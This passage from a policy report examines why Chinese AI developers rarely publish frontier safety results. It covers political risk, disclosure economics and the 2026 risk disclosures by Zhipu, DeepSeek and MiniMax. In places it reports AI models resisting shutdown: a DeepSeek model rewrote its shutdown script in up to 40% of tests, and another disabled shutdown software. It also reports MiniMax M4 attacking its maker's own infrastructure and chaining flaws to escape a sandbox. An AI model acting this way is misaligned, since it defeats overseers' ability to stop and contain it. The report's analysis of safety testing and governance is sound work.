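The founders of China's leading AI companies have taken little part in this debate. The Global Times got its criticism of Amodei from Liu, Xiao and a telecoms commentator, none of whom runs one of the nine developers. SCSP considers the companies' safety work real but their public discussion of it limited. Zhipu is a partial exception because it was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments.

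Founders have reasons to be quiet that have nothing to do with AI risk. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public about anything. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and the financial company Ant Group, criticised China's financial regulators in an October 2020 speech. Days later, the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing. Any Chinese founder would know that story, and it may discourage them from commenting on government policy, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to a company that published a test of its own model.

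There is one documented case of self-censorship at DeepSeek. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher there, wrote on a personal blog that AI could push society towards one of two extremes, communism or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies control most resources. After a sentence on how communism would raise living standards, Liu broke off to remark, "I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise" (Zhang's translation).

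Liu was worried about writing on communism, but he wrote frankly about AI in the same post. He expected AI to match or surpass his own work within six months to a year, and described companies as caught in an arms race that he had no choice but to join. He also wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

The post was still online on 18 September, and the state-owned outlet Yicai had covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek had neither defended Liu nor asked him to take the post down. The case shows that a DeepSeek employee thinks about the censors when he writes, and that the authorities tolerated some gloomy talk about AI. They might have been less tolerant if Liu had blamed a Chinese company or revealed a dangerous test result from inside DeepSeek.

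### From an admission to a ban

A Chinese company might fear that reporting a dangerous capability in its model, such as breaking into a well-defended network, would bring pressure from abroad. American officials could find the report unusually convincing, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They could then cite it when they propose to ban the model from government computers, warn cloud companies against hosting it, or tighten controls on chips. Tighter chip controls would hurt most, since Chinese developers are already short of advanced chips.

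Only some of the steps are documented:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company announces a dangerous capability | Documented in Zhipu's public warning about GLM-5.3 |
| American officials use the announcement against the company | Inferred |
| Evidence that Chinese models are dangerous leads to policy proposals | Documented by CNAS |
| Washington adopts a ban or export control because of a company's own safety report | Inferred |

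Amodei's essay links talk of danger to calls for chip controls. But it relied on predictions about AI in general and on a hostile view of China's government, and Amodei could have written it without any Chinese company admitting anything.

Governments have also acted against Chinese AI companies without such an admission. In early 2025, several governments banned DeepSeek from official devices, mainly over data security. That January, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, saying that Zhipu's research helped to modernise China's military. The listing wasn't a response to any safety disclosure, and it came even though Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments eight months earlier.

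### What American critics used as evidence

The June 2026 CNAS report is a good test of whether American critics use companies' own disclosures. Daniel Remler, who wrote it, previously led AI policy in a State Department office. He argues that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations and pose a serious and growing threat to American security.

One of the report's most striking findings is that agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This figure comes from CAISI's tests, not from DeepSeek. But CNAS also uses the kind of information that companies publish to promote their models, such as the size of Zhipu's GLM-5 and how close it came to American models on coding benchmarks. A company that promotes its model's abilities therefore already gives its critics material, and a separate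 safety report might not add much to it.

Remler mainly complains about a lack of evidence. The Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release, leaving what the report calls an "analytical vacuum". The report makes six recommendations for filling it, including publishing a national security assessment within 72 hours of each Chinese release, setting up a classified programme to test Chinese models by attacking them, and meeting monthly with allies. None of the recommendations is a ban or a new export control.

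A Chinese executive could draw opposite lessons from this. Analysts in Washington are looking for evidence that Chinese models are dangerous, and would surely quote a company that supplied some. Remler also complains that the most rigorous research and the most consequential regulation have focused on American developers and given Chinese ones "a free pass". The leading American companies publish far more about risk, but their models have also been the most capable, which is reason enough for researchers and regulators to study them first. The difference in scrutiny is therefore weak evidence that silence works.

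Staying silent about danger will help a company less if the US government tests its models anyway. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek under an American plan that requires federal testing of frontier AI from China, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. If a model's weights are open, the testers don't need the company's help.

The distillation accusations of September 2026 were based on another kind of evidence. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the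 United States of pursuing a monopoly.

Judging from how distillation works, the accusations probably didn't depend on a Chinese safety report, which would be an unlikely source of evidence. The American companies would naturally look for distillation in their own records, which show who sent their models huge numbers of questions.

Such a report could still help the accusers. A full description of safety training would have to include the source of the examples, and a company that had used Claude or GPT to write them would be admitting to something close to what the agencies alleged. That is a good reason to be vague about training data, but not to withhold the results of tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

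Chinese companies also have little to gain in Washington from being open about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to the most advanced computing. A company could similarly ask what it would gain by sharing its test results, since no American official has offered to relax chip controls in return.

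### Beijing talks about losing control too

Chinese officials discuss the dangers of AI publicly, so the subject itself is not taboo. Version 2.0 of the official AI Safety Governance Framework warned in 2025 that AI might gain "self-awareness", escape human control and seek outside resources to copy itself. The Carnegie Endowment observed that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched an association that describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Around the same time, one of the country's seven top officials warned at the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained AI competition, and national plans for technical standards mentioned frontier risks, as AI Safety in China reported.

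The row over Amodei's essay didn't change this. On a visit to Washington later in September 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI must stay under human control. The White House announced that the two governments would hold a regular dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

Chinese scientists also test models for dangerous behavior. In February 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory published a new version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which added a test of whether models can replicate themselves with limited resources. The laboratory also proposed ways to reduce the risks it studied and urged collective action. It had named DeepSeek's models in its 2025 warning about self-replication. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model was safer than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to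 shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

A nonprofit such as Shanghai AI Laboratory probably risks less than a company by publishing such findings, because it depends less on selling a model to customers. Officials have also warned that AI in general might escape control, but a company can't tell from this what will happen if it says so about its own product. Chinese scientists' openness is therefore good evidence that the topic is permitted, but weaker evidence that companies feel free to discuss it.

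DeepSeek's recent conduct is better evidence. It commissioned an outside assessment of one of its models from Concordia AI, for a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the outcome (Concordia AI, *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, 2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. A company that expected serious trouble from any mention of danger would be unlikely to pay for a report it couldn't control. In December DeepSeek also published a policy that names cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control as its key risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

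### Silence draws suspicion as well

A company that keeps quiet can still be drawn into political arguments. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, attributed DeepSeek's weak safeguards to the Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. With little public information about how DeepSeek made its safety decisions, outsiders could easily assume the worst. The SemiAnalysis count turned the missing results into international news, and China Economic Review mentioned the possibility of private tests only briefly, at the end of its report.

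A company could ease some of this suspicion by publishing a safety framework, which doesn't have to admit to any dangerous capability. Fear of governments is therefore a plausible reason to withhold an alarming result, but a weak reason not to publish a framework.

Each Chinese AI company also has a reason to let another publish alarming results first. If Moonshot published such a result about its own model, it would face the questions from Beijing and Washington itself, whereas if it publishes nothing, it shares the general suspicion of Chinese AI with every other Chinese developer.

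## Does competition reward silence about safety?

Competition probably rewards Chinese AI companies for keeping poor safety results private and rewards them only modestly for publishing good ones. But if customers give safety little attention, a company also has little commercial reason to run safety tests. Competition can therefore explain why a company never did safety work about as easily as why it hid that work.

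### What it costs to publish

Publishing requires engineers to write up the results and managers to approve them, which is a small expense for a company that has already run the tests. The tests cost more, but still little by the standards of the largest American companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that OpenAI would have to spend about $25 million to match the work of two nonprofit testers, METR and Apollo Research. This is a thousandth or less of what its author expects OpenAI's next big model to cost.

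The same $25 million would be a much heavier burden for a Chinese start-up. Zhipu, legally named Knowledge Atlas Technology, spent 3.18 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The tests would have cost nearly 6% of that budget, or about a quarter of the company's revenue. Zhipu also told shareholders that customers had wanted more computing power than it could supply since February 2026, so any chips used for safety tests would be unavailable to paying customers.

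A company could do useful tests for far less than $25 million. The cost of testing is a reason not to test, but it can't explain why a company would hide results it has already paid for.

Safety testing can also put a company behind its competitors by delaying its releases. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in a newsletter on AI research, estimates that Zhipu releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Chinese developers use the time that American companies spend on testing to keep raising their benchmark scores. But a company can publish its safety results after launch, as several have done. And when Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 as a precaution, it still sold access to the model through its coding subscription.

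Bad headlines could be expensive for a company that depends on investors' enthusiasm. Caproasia's *China $119 Billion Hong Kong-Listed Artificial Intelligence Startup Zhipu AI* (2026) reports that by late June Zhipu's shares had risen 1,717% from their listing price in January. The company was then worth $119 billion, more than a thousand times its 2025 revenue, and planned to raise billions by selling more shares. Publishing an alarming test result the week before such a sale could lose the company far more money than it spent on the test.

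A company can also lose customers if its distributors become worried about its product. In December 2024 Apple removed a version of Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, from its App Store in some countries for about two months, and average daily downloads fell by about 16,800. Apple gave no reason. MiniMax told investors that it knew of no defect or illegality behind the removal, but it still changed the app's features to improve risk management.

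MiniMax also warned investors that people had sued other AI companies over chatbots that allegedly contributed to self-harm. If MiniMax published a test showing that Talkie handled conversations about self-harm badly, it would give future plaintiffs evidence.

### What a company could gain

The main gain from publishing safety work is trust, and foreign buyers may be the most likely to pay for it. Asia Society reports that text models earn little in China, so foreign demand has become the main source of growth, and a rising share of Chinese developers' revenue comes from abroad. A foreign bank that doubts Chinese models might want to see security tests before it buys one.

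At least one American company has made safety part of what it sells. In a comparison of AI companies, the brokerage KGI (2026) describes Anthropic's models as "safety-first and stability-oriented" and says they mainly serve businesses. It describes Zhipu by its business services and coding tool, and MiniMax by its companion app and overseas growth.

Publishing can also help with recruitment. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at Chinese companies see open releases as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. A good safety paper could do the same for its authors.

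A company that publishes a testing method might also see regulators adopt it. But companies help write the rules, so they can influence them without publishing anything. Zhipu alone worked on four industry standards in 2025.

### How the balance differs between companies

Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own servers. These customers can ask for test results during negotiations and agree to keep them confidential. Safety work could plausibly reach customers this way without becoming public, but there is no evidence of how often they ask for it. Zhipu's online business is smaller but nearly quadrupled in 2025, and its subscribers can't negotiate in the same way.

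KGI says that a high proportion of MiniMax's revenue comes from overseas, with Talkie leading its expansion. MiniMax therefore has more to gain from foreign trust than Zhipu, and more to lose if an app store or a court sees a bad safety result.

Alibaba can more easily afford tests, and bad news about one model would matter less to it because it also earns money from shopping and cloud computing. It also has good reason to court foreign customers. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, called open source Europe's best opportunity in AI, which fits the company's efforts to spread Qwen around the world. If European customers were insisting on published frontier tests, Alibaba would be one of the first companies to supply them. It has not published such tests for its flagship, which suggests that few customers insist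 on them.

DeepSeek has the least to lose commercially. Asia Society describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its valuation depends on its reputation as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will support it. Bad test results could hurt that reputation, but DeepSeek has less revenue at stake than a company that relies on subscriptions. This may change as it takes on more investors. In October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent, according to Peng.

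### What Zhipu and MiniMax tell investors

Companies that sell shares in Hong Kong have to describe the risks to their business. In its 2025 results, Knowledge Atlas Technology listed twelve principal risks, including tougher regulation, strong competitors and dependence on outside suppliers of computing power. The list did not include the risk that its models might be dangerous. The company said the list was not exhaustive and referred readers to its prospectus, so the omission is only weak evidence of its priorities.

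MiniMax was more direct when it applied to list its shares. It warned that advanced AI might develop unexpected abilities, such as strategic planning or deception, and pursue goals that conflict with those of users or society. It added that competitive pressure could worsen these risks. MiniMax's managers clearly know about frontier risks, but the warning doesn't show that they test for them, because a company has a legal incentive to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, whether or not it has looked into it.

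Zhipu gave shareholders more detail about its internal procedures. An ethics committee must approve models before development begins, and an internal team tests the company's defences by attacking them. Zhipu also keeps a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, fifty times the minimum in the national standard, and its rules for annotators follow "core socialist values". Outsiders see little of the results, but much of this work is content security rather than frontier safety.

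### Why silence should look like bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered sellers who can stay silent about what they know but can't lie. If buyers know that a seller has information and could share it for free, they will take silence as a sign of bad news, so nearly every seller does better by disclosing.

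To see why, suppose many AI companies have each tested a model and given it a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers value a company at its score if they can see it, and otherwise at the score they expect it to have. The numbers in this example and those that follow are illustrative.

If every company kept quiet, buyers would expect a score of 50, the average. Companies above 50 would gain by publishing. Once they did, buyers would know that the silent companies scored between 0 and 50, and would expect 25. Companies above 25 would then publish too, lowering the expected score to 12.5. This would continue until only a company with a score of 0, which has nothing to gain by publishing, stayed silent.

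Chinese AI companies don't behave as the theory predicts. It assumes that publishing has no downside for a company and that everyone knows which companies have tested their models, and these assumptions may not hold for Chinese companies.

### If publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first assumption in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). In his model, disclosing information harms a company, for example because competitors use what it reveals. The best companies still disclose because they gain more than they lose, while the rest stay silent.

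Call the cost *c* and the score that separates the two groups *t*. The silent companies score between 0 and *t*, so buyers expect *t*/2 from them. A company that scores exactly *t* must do equally well either way. If it publishes, it gets its score minus the cost, and if it stays silent, it gets what buyers expect:

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

With a cost of 10, companies that score below 20 stay silent, and buyers expect each of them to score 10. A company that scores 30 is left with 20 if it publishes, which is better than the 10 it would get by staying silent. One that scores 15 would be left with only 5, so it stays silent. The formula works for costs up to 50, where even the best company gains nothing by publishing and everyone is silent.

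### If nobody knows who has tested

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye assumed that companies can disclose information for free, but that investors can't tell whether a company has any. A company that stays silent about a bad result then looks the same to investors as one that has no result.

Suppose there are 200 companies, and only half have tested their models. The 100 untested companies can't prove that they haven't tested. Their models are no better or worse than the others, so their true scores also average 50. Among the 100 tested companies, those that score below *t* stay silent. There are about *t* of them, with an average score of *t*/2. The score buyers expect from a silent company is the average for the whole silent group:

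(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (100 + *t*)

A tested company publishes if its score is higher than this value and stays silent if it is lower. Setting the expression equal to the cutoff score *t* gives *t*² + 200*t* = 10,000, so *t* is about 41.

So about 41 tested companies and the 100 untested ones stay silent, which means about 29% of silent companies have tested. A buyer who sees no safety report can't tell whether the company is hiding a bad result.

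### How much testing could this hide?

Dye's theory allows for some hidden tests, but not many when so few companies publish. Buyers expect a silent company to score below 50, because some silent companies have tested and are hiding poor scores. Every tested company that scores above 50 therefore publishes, so more than half of tested companies publish.

We can apply this to the SemiAnalysis count, which China Economic Review reports as 31 releases with published results and 826 without. If uncertainty about who had tested were the only reason for silence, fewer than 31 of the 826 could have been tested privately. This is a rough calculation, because many releases are minor variants and their developers don't decide separately about each one. But it suggests that uncertainty alone wouldn't lead developers to hide a large amount of testing.

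Companies could keep much more work private because of the cost of publishing, since Verrecchia assumed that all the silent companies had information. But for only 3.6% of companies to publish in the earlier example, the cost would have to be about 48, which is nearly half the difference in value between the best and worst models and far more than the cost of writing up a test.

A much smaller cost can keep companies silent if buyers don't care much about safety. Suppose they care only a fifth as much as before, so that a perfect score adds 20 to a company's value instead of 100. If every company is silent, buyers add 10 to the value of each. A company with a perfect score could raise this to 20 by publishing, but a cost of 10 would cancel the gain, so even the best company would have no reason to publish. In the earlier example, the same cost silenced only the worst fifth of companies.

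Some evidence suggests that buyers and investors care more about other things than safety. According to Interconnects, benchmark scores have a very direct effect on Zhipu's share price. Asia Society says Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as a research priority of their own.

This makes commercial silence easy to explain, but it counts against the invisible-work hypothesis. A company whose customers would barely notice a good safety score has little to gain from measuring it. The companies in Verrecchia's model already had their information, while a real developer has to decide whether to pay for it.

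### Are safety methods trade secrets?

Companies that give away their models are unlikely to keep safety work private to protect valuable know-how. MiniMax told investors that competitors could use its open models to build rival products, but released them anyway. In a document for shareholders, Knowledge Atlas Technology explained that it had halved the cost of running its models by changing how they process long texts, and named the system it uses for reinforcement learning.

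Companies have also become more open with their models over time. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Alibaba limited some versions of its Qwen 2.5 models to research use, but released Qwen3 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The success of such models pressured other companies to follow. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models, yet in June 2025 the company released the weights of Ernie 4.5.

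Interconnects attributes much of Zhipu's success to the large and varied set of practice tasks it uses to train its models, which competitors can't recover from the open weights. The safety equivalents are the examples that teach a model what to refuse, the prompts that testers use to attack it, and the filters around the company's own service. Trade secrecy is a reasonable explanation for withholding these, especially for closed models. But a company can report a result, such as its model refusing 92% of dangerous biology questions, without revealing the questions.

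Safety know-how gives a competitor an advantage only if customers will pay for a safer model. If they will, the company that developed it has a good reason to show them its results, and if they won't, that company loses little by sharing its methods.

### Why capability papers are different

A better commercial explanation is that companies expect different reactions to safety papers and capability papers. A capability paper attracts users, recruits and investors, and these gains can outweigh the loss of some know-how. Zhipu, formally Knowledge Atlas Technology, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all integrated GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release, so competitors that learned from its work had also become its users.

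A safety result rarely brings gains like these. Suppose Lanting, the invented start-up, has found that its new coding model solves 70% of a set of difficult programming problems and refuses 92% of dangerous biology questions. The coding score gives developers a reason to try the model, but most of them have no reason to act on the refusal rate. A journalist, however, can report that the model answers 8% of the dangerous questions, and a competitor whose model refuses 95% can advertise the difference. If no competitor has published a rate, readers can't tell whether 92% is good.

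Lanting can also choose which capabilities to advertise. If its model is poor at mathematics, it can publish coding scores and omit the mathematics ones, and few readers will mind. But a safety report that left out biology would be much less reassuring.

Hacking is a partial exception, because skill at it can be both a selling point and a risk. When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it called the model its most capable for cybersecurity and said it could help defenders find and fix weaknesses, but acknowledged that attackers could use the same abilities. A developer can sell this skill to security teams, so it has a commercial reason to publish the score. It doesn't have that reason to publish a score for skill at making pathogens, because there is no market for that skill among people who buy coding tools.

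DeepSeek did publish bad news about R1, probably because the prestige of a paper in Nature was worth some embarrassment.

Capability papers bring more rewards than safety papers. This explains missing test results better than trade secrecy does, and it applies even to companies that publish almost everything else. It explains the lack of safety frameworks less well, but a framework also puts a company at a commercial disadvantage, because it commits the company to delay a dangerous model while competitors can release theirs.

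### The same incentives in the West

Western companies also gain more from good benchmark scores than from bad safety results, and some of them publish very little about safety. According to the newsletter Interconnects, SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, releases models at a pace much closer to that of the Chinese developers than to that of OpenAI or Anthropic. The newsletter also reports that a remarkable number of companies routinely raise their scores by buying training data for the benchmarks where their models are behind.

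OpenAI and Anthropic have different customers and investors from Chinese companies, and now face different laws, so they gain more from being open about safety. They have also been able to test for months because demand for their models has stayed strong. If faster Chinese releases took many of their customers, they too would face pressure to shorten testing, and would have less to report.

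## Why have some companies begun to disclose more?

Between August and December 2026, Zhipu, DeepSeek and MiniMax each disclosed more about the dangers of their models than Chinese companies usually do. All three answer to the same regulators as their quieter competitors, so neither Chinese law nor fear of officials makes such disclosure impossible. What they published and what they held back can help show which reasons for silence are strong.

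### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

In August 2026 Zhipu warned of GLM-5.3's hacking skills and delayed releasing its weights for two weeks. Axios reported that Zhipu had deliberately trained the model in these skills, using cyber tasks in controlled environments. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks, it ranked behind only those two among the models Zhipu tested.

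Zhipu also opened a website where it said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers worldwide.

GLM-5.3 scored almost twice as high on CyberGym as GLM-5 had six months earlier, and this time Zhipu linked a decision about the release to the model's hacking ability.

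Zhipu was much vaguer about its safety tests. In the launch text that Interconnects quotes, it promised to release the complete weights once "the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations" were finished. It didn't say there which evaluations it meant, what result would delay the release further, or whether it would publish the results. It had also already announced a date, which would have made it hard to delay the release over a bad result. Even so, SemiAnalysis thought GLM-5.3 came closer to having a proper launch-day assessment than any other model in its count.

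The delay gave less protection than it might seem to. Subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, although Zhipu screened their requests and monitored the model's written reasoning. Neither safeguard applies to downloaded weights, and Zhipu acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used them. Interconnects concluded that this type of safety "barely matters" when open weights will follow. That seems too harsh, because defenders can repair some flaws in two weeks. Zhipu gave selected security partners early access and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

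### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risks", a term it treats as another name for frontier risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) lists the policy's four risk areas as cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control (including models that copy or improve themselves).

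DeepSeek distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Liu, a reporter for the business news outlet Yicai, explains that a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, DeepSeek therefore plans to test capabilities and tendencies separately, and to test whether its safeguards work.

A model that DeepSeek approves for its website or programming interface will need a second approval before the company releases the weights. Testers must first examine the model in all four areas without the filters that protect DeepSeek's own service. ChinaTechNews reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's safeguards and 40% without them.

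DeepSeek then compares the model with other companies' models and puts it in one of three tiers. It does this separately for each risk area, because a model with modest overall scores could still be unusually dangerous in one of them.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
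| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyses the risk against its red lines, adds safeguards, considers a phased release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | DeepSeek documents internally that the remaining risk is safely below its red lines, and the ethics committee approves |

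If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability.

Because the tiers are relative, a model's tier can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 90, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it in L2. If Moonshot then releases the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

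The argument for this is reasonable, since an attacker could download Moonshot's model anyway and DeepSeek's release would add little danger. But if several companies reasoned this way, each could release a model slightly below the current best, and attackers would have more models to choose from, some of them cheaper to run or easier to modify. The rule also gives DeepSeek no reason to withhold a model that is too dangerous in absolute terms if a competitor has already released a more dangerous one.

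The choice of test matters too, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment and has set no fixed numerical limits. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 would have been in L3 for cyberattacks based on its CyberGym score, but probably in L2 based on its ExploitBench result. DeepSeek's experts would have to decide which test to rely on, and their decision might determine whether the stricter condition applies.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts can join when necessary. DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate safety to be independent of those who manage releases. But the committee that makes the final decision includes staff from the model and product teams, who have an interest in a launch. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep to such policies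 when the policies conflict with commercial interests.

### Earlier work or new promises?

Parts of the policy suggest that DeepSeek had already been working on these risks. The published document is a summary, so a longer version presumably exists. According to National Business Daily, DeepSeek calls the policy an internal framework and says it has already set up the committee. DeepSeek had also commissioned Concordia AI's assessment of V4 Pro before publishing the policy.

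None of this shows how long DeepSeek has followed such procedures. Yicai Global describes the committee as newly established. The coverage of the policy is about rules for future models and does not include results from the private tests DeepSeek reportedly ran in 2025.

DeepSeek's earlier releases are hard to interpret. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety testing in V3.2's system card, the document that describes the model, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested it privately. Chang and Hsiao had already covered the report of a private evaluation by then, so DeepSeek may well have had frontier results when it published the card. It may also never have tested V3.2. The policy is better evidence of new commitments than of a large hidden programme.

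DeepSeek has promised that each new model card, the document released alongside a model, will confirm which risks the company evaluated and explain why it decided to release the model. But ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin for top-tier models. A reader may therefore learn that DeepSeek tested a model for biological risks and found the danger acceptable, but not how the model scored or how close it came to the red line.

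SemiAnalysis would define a statement like that as a safety disclosure without a published result, so DeepSeek could follow its policy fully without adding to the 3.6%. The statements would still be useful, because outsiders would at least know which models DeepSeek says it has tested.

### MiniMax and the other companies

On the day DeepSeek published its policy, MiniMax launched M4, which it calls its most intelligent model yet. According to TrustList's software directory entry *MiniMax M4* (2026), the company promised to release the weights after internal and external safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. MiniMax also reduced some of M4's hacking abilities in the public version and limited a separate Cyber edition to approved security research institutions.

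MiniMax was unusually frank about the reasons. In Ma's account for the Global Times, the company said M4 could break published encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken, find serious unknown flaws in widely used code, and link several flaws to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. M4 had also shown that it could attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, which led the company to strengthen its defences.

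These findings came from benchmark tests and from reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. MiniMax may therefore have discovered some of them while trying to improve M4, not through a planned safety assessment. Ma gives no success rates or test conditions, so it is hard to tell how easily an ordinary attacker could get M4 to do the same.

The disclosure was also good advertising. A separate MiniMax article, *Practical cryptanalysis with MiniMax's latest Internal Model*, promotes one of the same skills. A company that sells coding tools can benefit from a reputation for cryptanalysis, even if it has to restrict part of the product.

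The evidence on Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot is much weaker. Ma says only that they have "reportedly disclosed" new restrictions to curb misuse, without saying what the restrictions are, when they began or which models they cover. Moonshot had a reason to act, because American and British testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

A company may keep a model closed for commercial reasons rather than for safety. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its programming interface. Graham Webster, writing for Tech Policy Press, thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has the servers to run the model itself and wants to sell customers other cloud services. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed releasing the weights of its largest models and sought a share of the revenue from other companies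 that host them.

### What a state-backed laboratory publishes

Shanghai AI Laboratory published frontier-risk results on named models more than a year before DeepSeek's policy. In July 2025, it released its risk management framework with Concordia AI, together with an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that Chinese researchers had previously done little on strategic deception, autonomous AI research or the spread of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory studied risks similar to those American and British testers examine, and used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's testing software.

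Companies may feel less free than the laboratory to publish such results, because the laboratory doesn't have to protect sales of the models it tests. Elmgren and colleagues also considered Chinese safety work far less mature than American work, so the laboratory's openness doesn't imply that companies had done much similar work.

The laboratory's framework has influenced at least one company, DeepSeek, whose policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0. DeepSeek didn't have to invent its own, and a company that borrows an established framework also has some protection if critics say it has exaggerated the danger.

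### Why the change came in 2026

The best-supported explanation is that the models became more dangerous. Zhipu's warning came after a large rise in hacking scores, and MiniMax's restrictions also apply to hacking. DeepSeek tied its strictest rules to the most capable models. Zhipu and MiniMax mostly disclosed their models' hacking abilities. If companies had become more open about safety in general, we would expect them to publish more results on biology and deception as well.

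Official encouragement probably helped. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for more open source but also for better measures to prevent loss of control. DeepSeek's policy is similar in that the company defends open weights while making its most capable ones harder to release. TC260's Governance Framework 3.0 and the export-control draft followed in September and October, too late to explain Zhipu's August warning, but they could have influenced DeepSeek and MiniMax.

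DeepSeek may have set up its ethics committee mainly to comply with the law. The measures that MIIT and other institutions issued in April 2026 require companies to have committees that review AI projects, and DeepSeek's committee has a very similar name and purpose. The measures don't require the three tiers or tests without filters, so compliance wouldn't explain most of the policy.

The export draft may also help explain MiniMax's choices. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, above the draft's limit of two trillion, and the draft would restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. Ma reports that MiniMax will give the restricted abilities only to domestic institutions. This would avoid an export problem, although MiniMax hasn't given that as its reason.

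Companies also have an interest in preventing stricter state rules. Webster argues that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but probably would only if it saw risks that nobody could reduce and that outweighed the benefits. A company that depends on open weights can make such a ban less likely by showing that it can control its own releases.

Imitation explains the form of the new restrictions better than their timing. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to organisations it trusted, then developed a weaker version for the public. Zhipu's early access for security partners and MiniMax's separate Cyber edition are similar. DeepSeek and MiniMax both made their announcements on 3 December, so neither can have been reacting to the other's, but they may have been reacting to the same American examples. 刘 points out that OpenAI had described pausing some internal training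 in November, and that Anthropic had postponed the training of its next model.

Imitation is hard to separate from official encouragement. According to Elmgren and colleagues, the Chinese commitments of December 2024, which came from an industry alliance under CAICT, closely mirrored the ones made in Seoul. The Seoul commitments were meant to make companies identify red lines and plan what to do if a model crossed them, according to the Carnegie Endowment. DeepSeek's policy does both, so a foreign idea may have reached DeepSeek through a Chinese official body.

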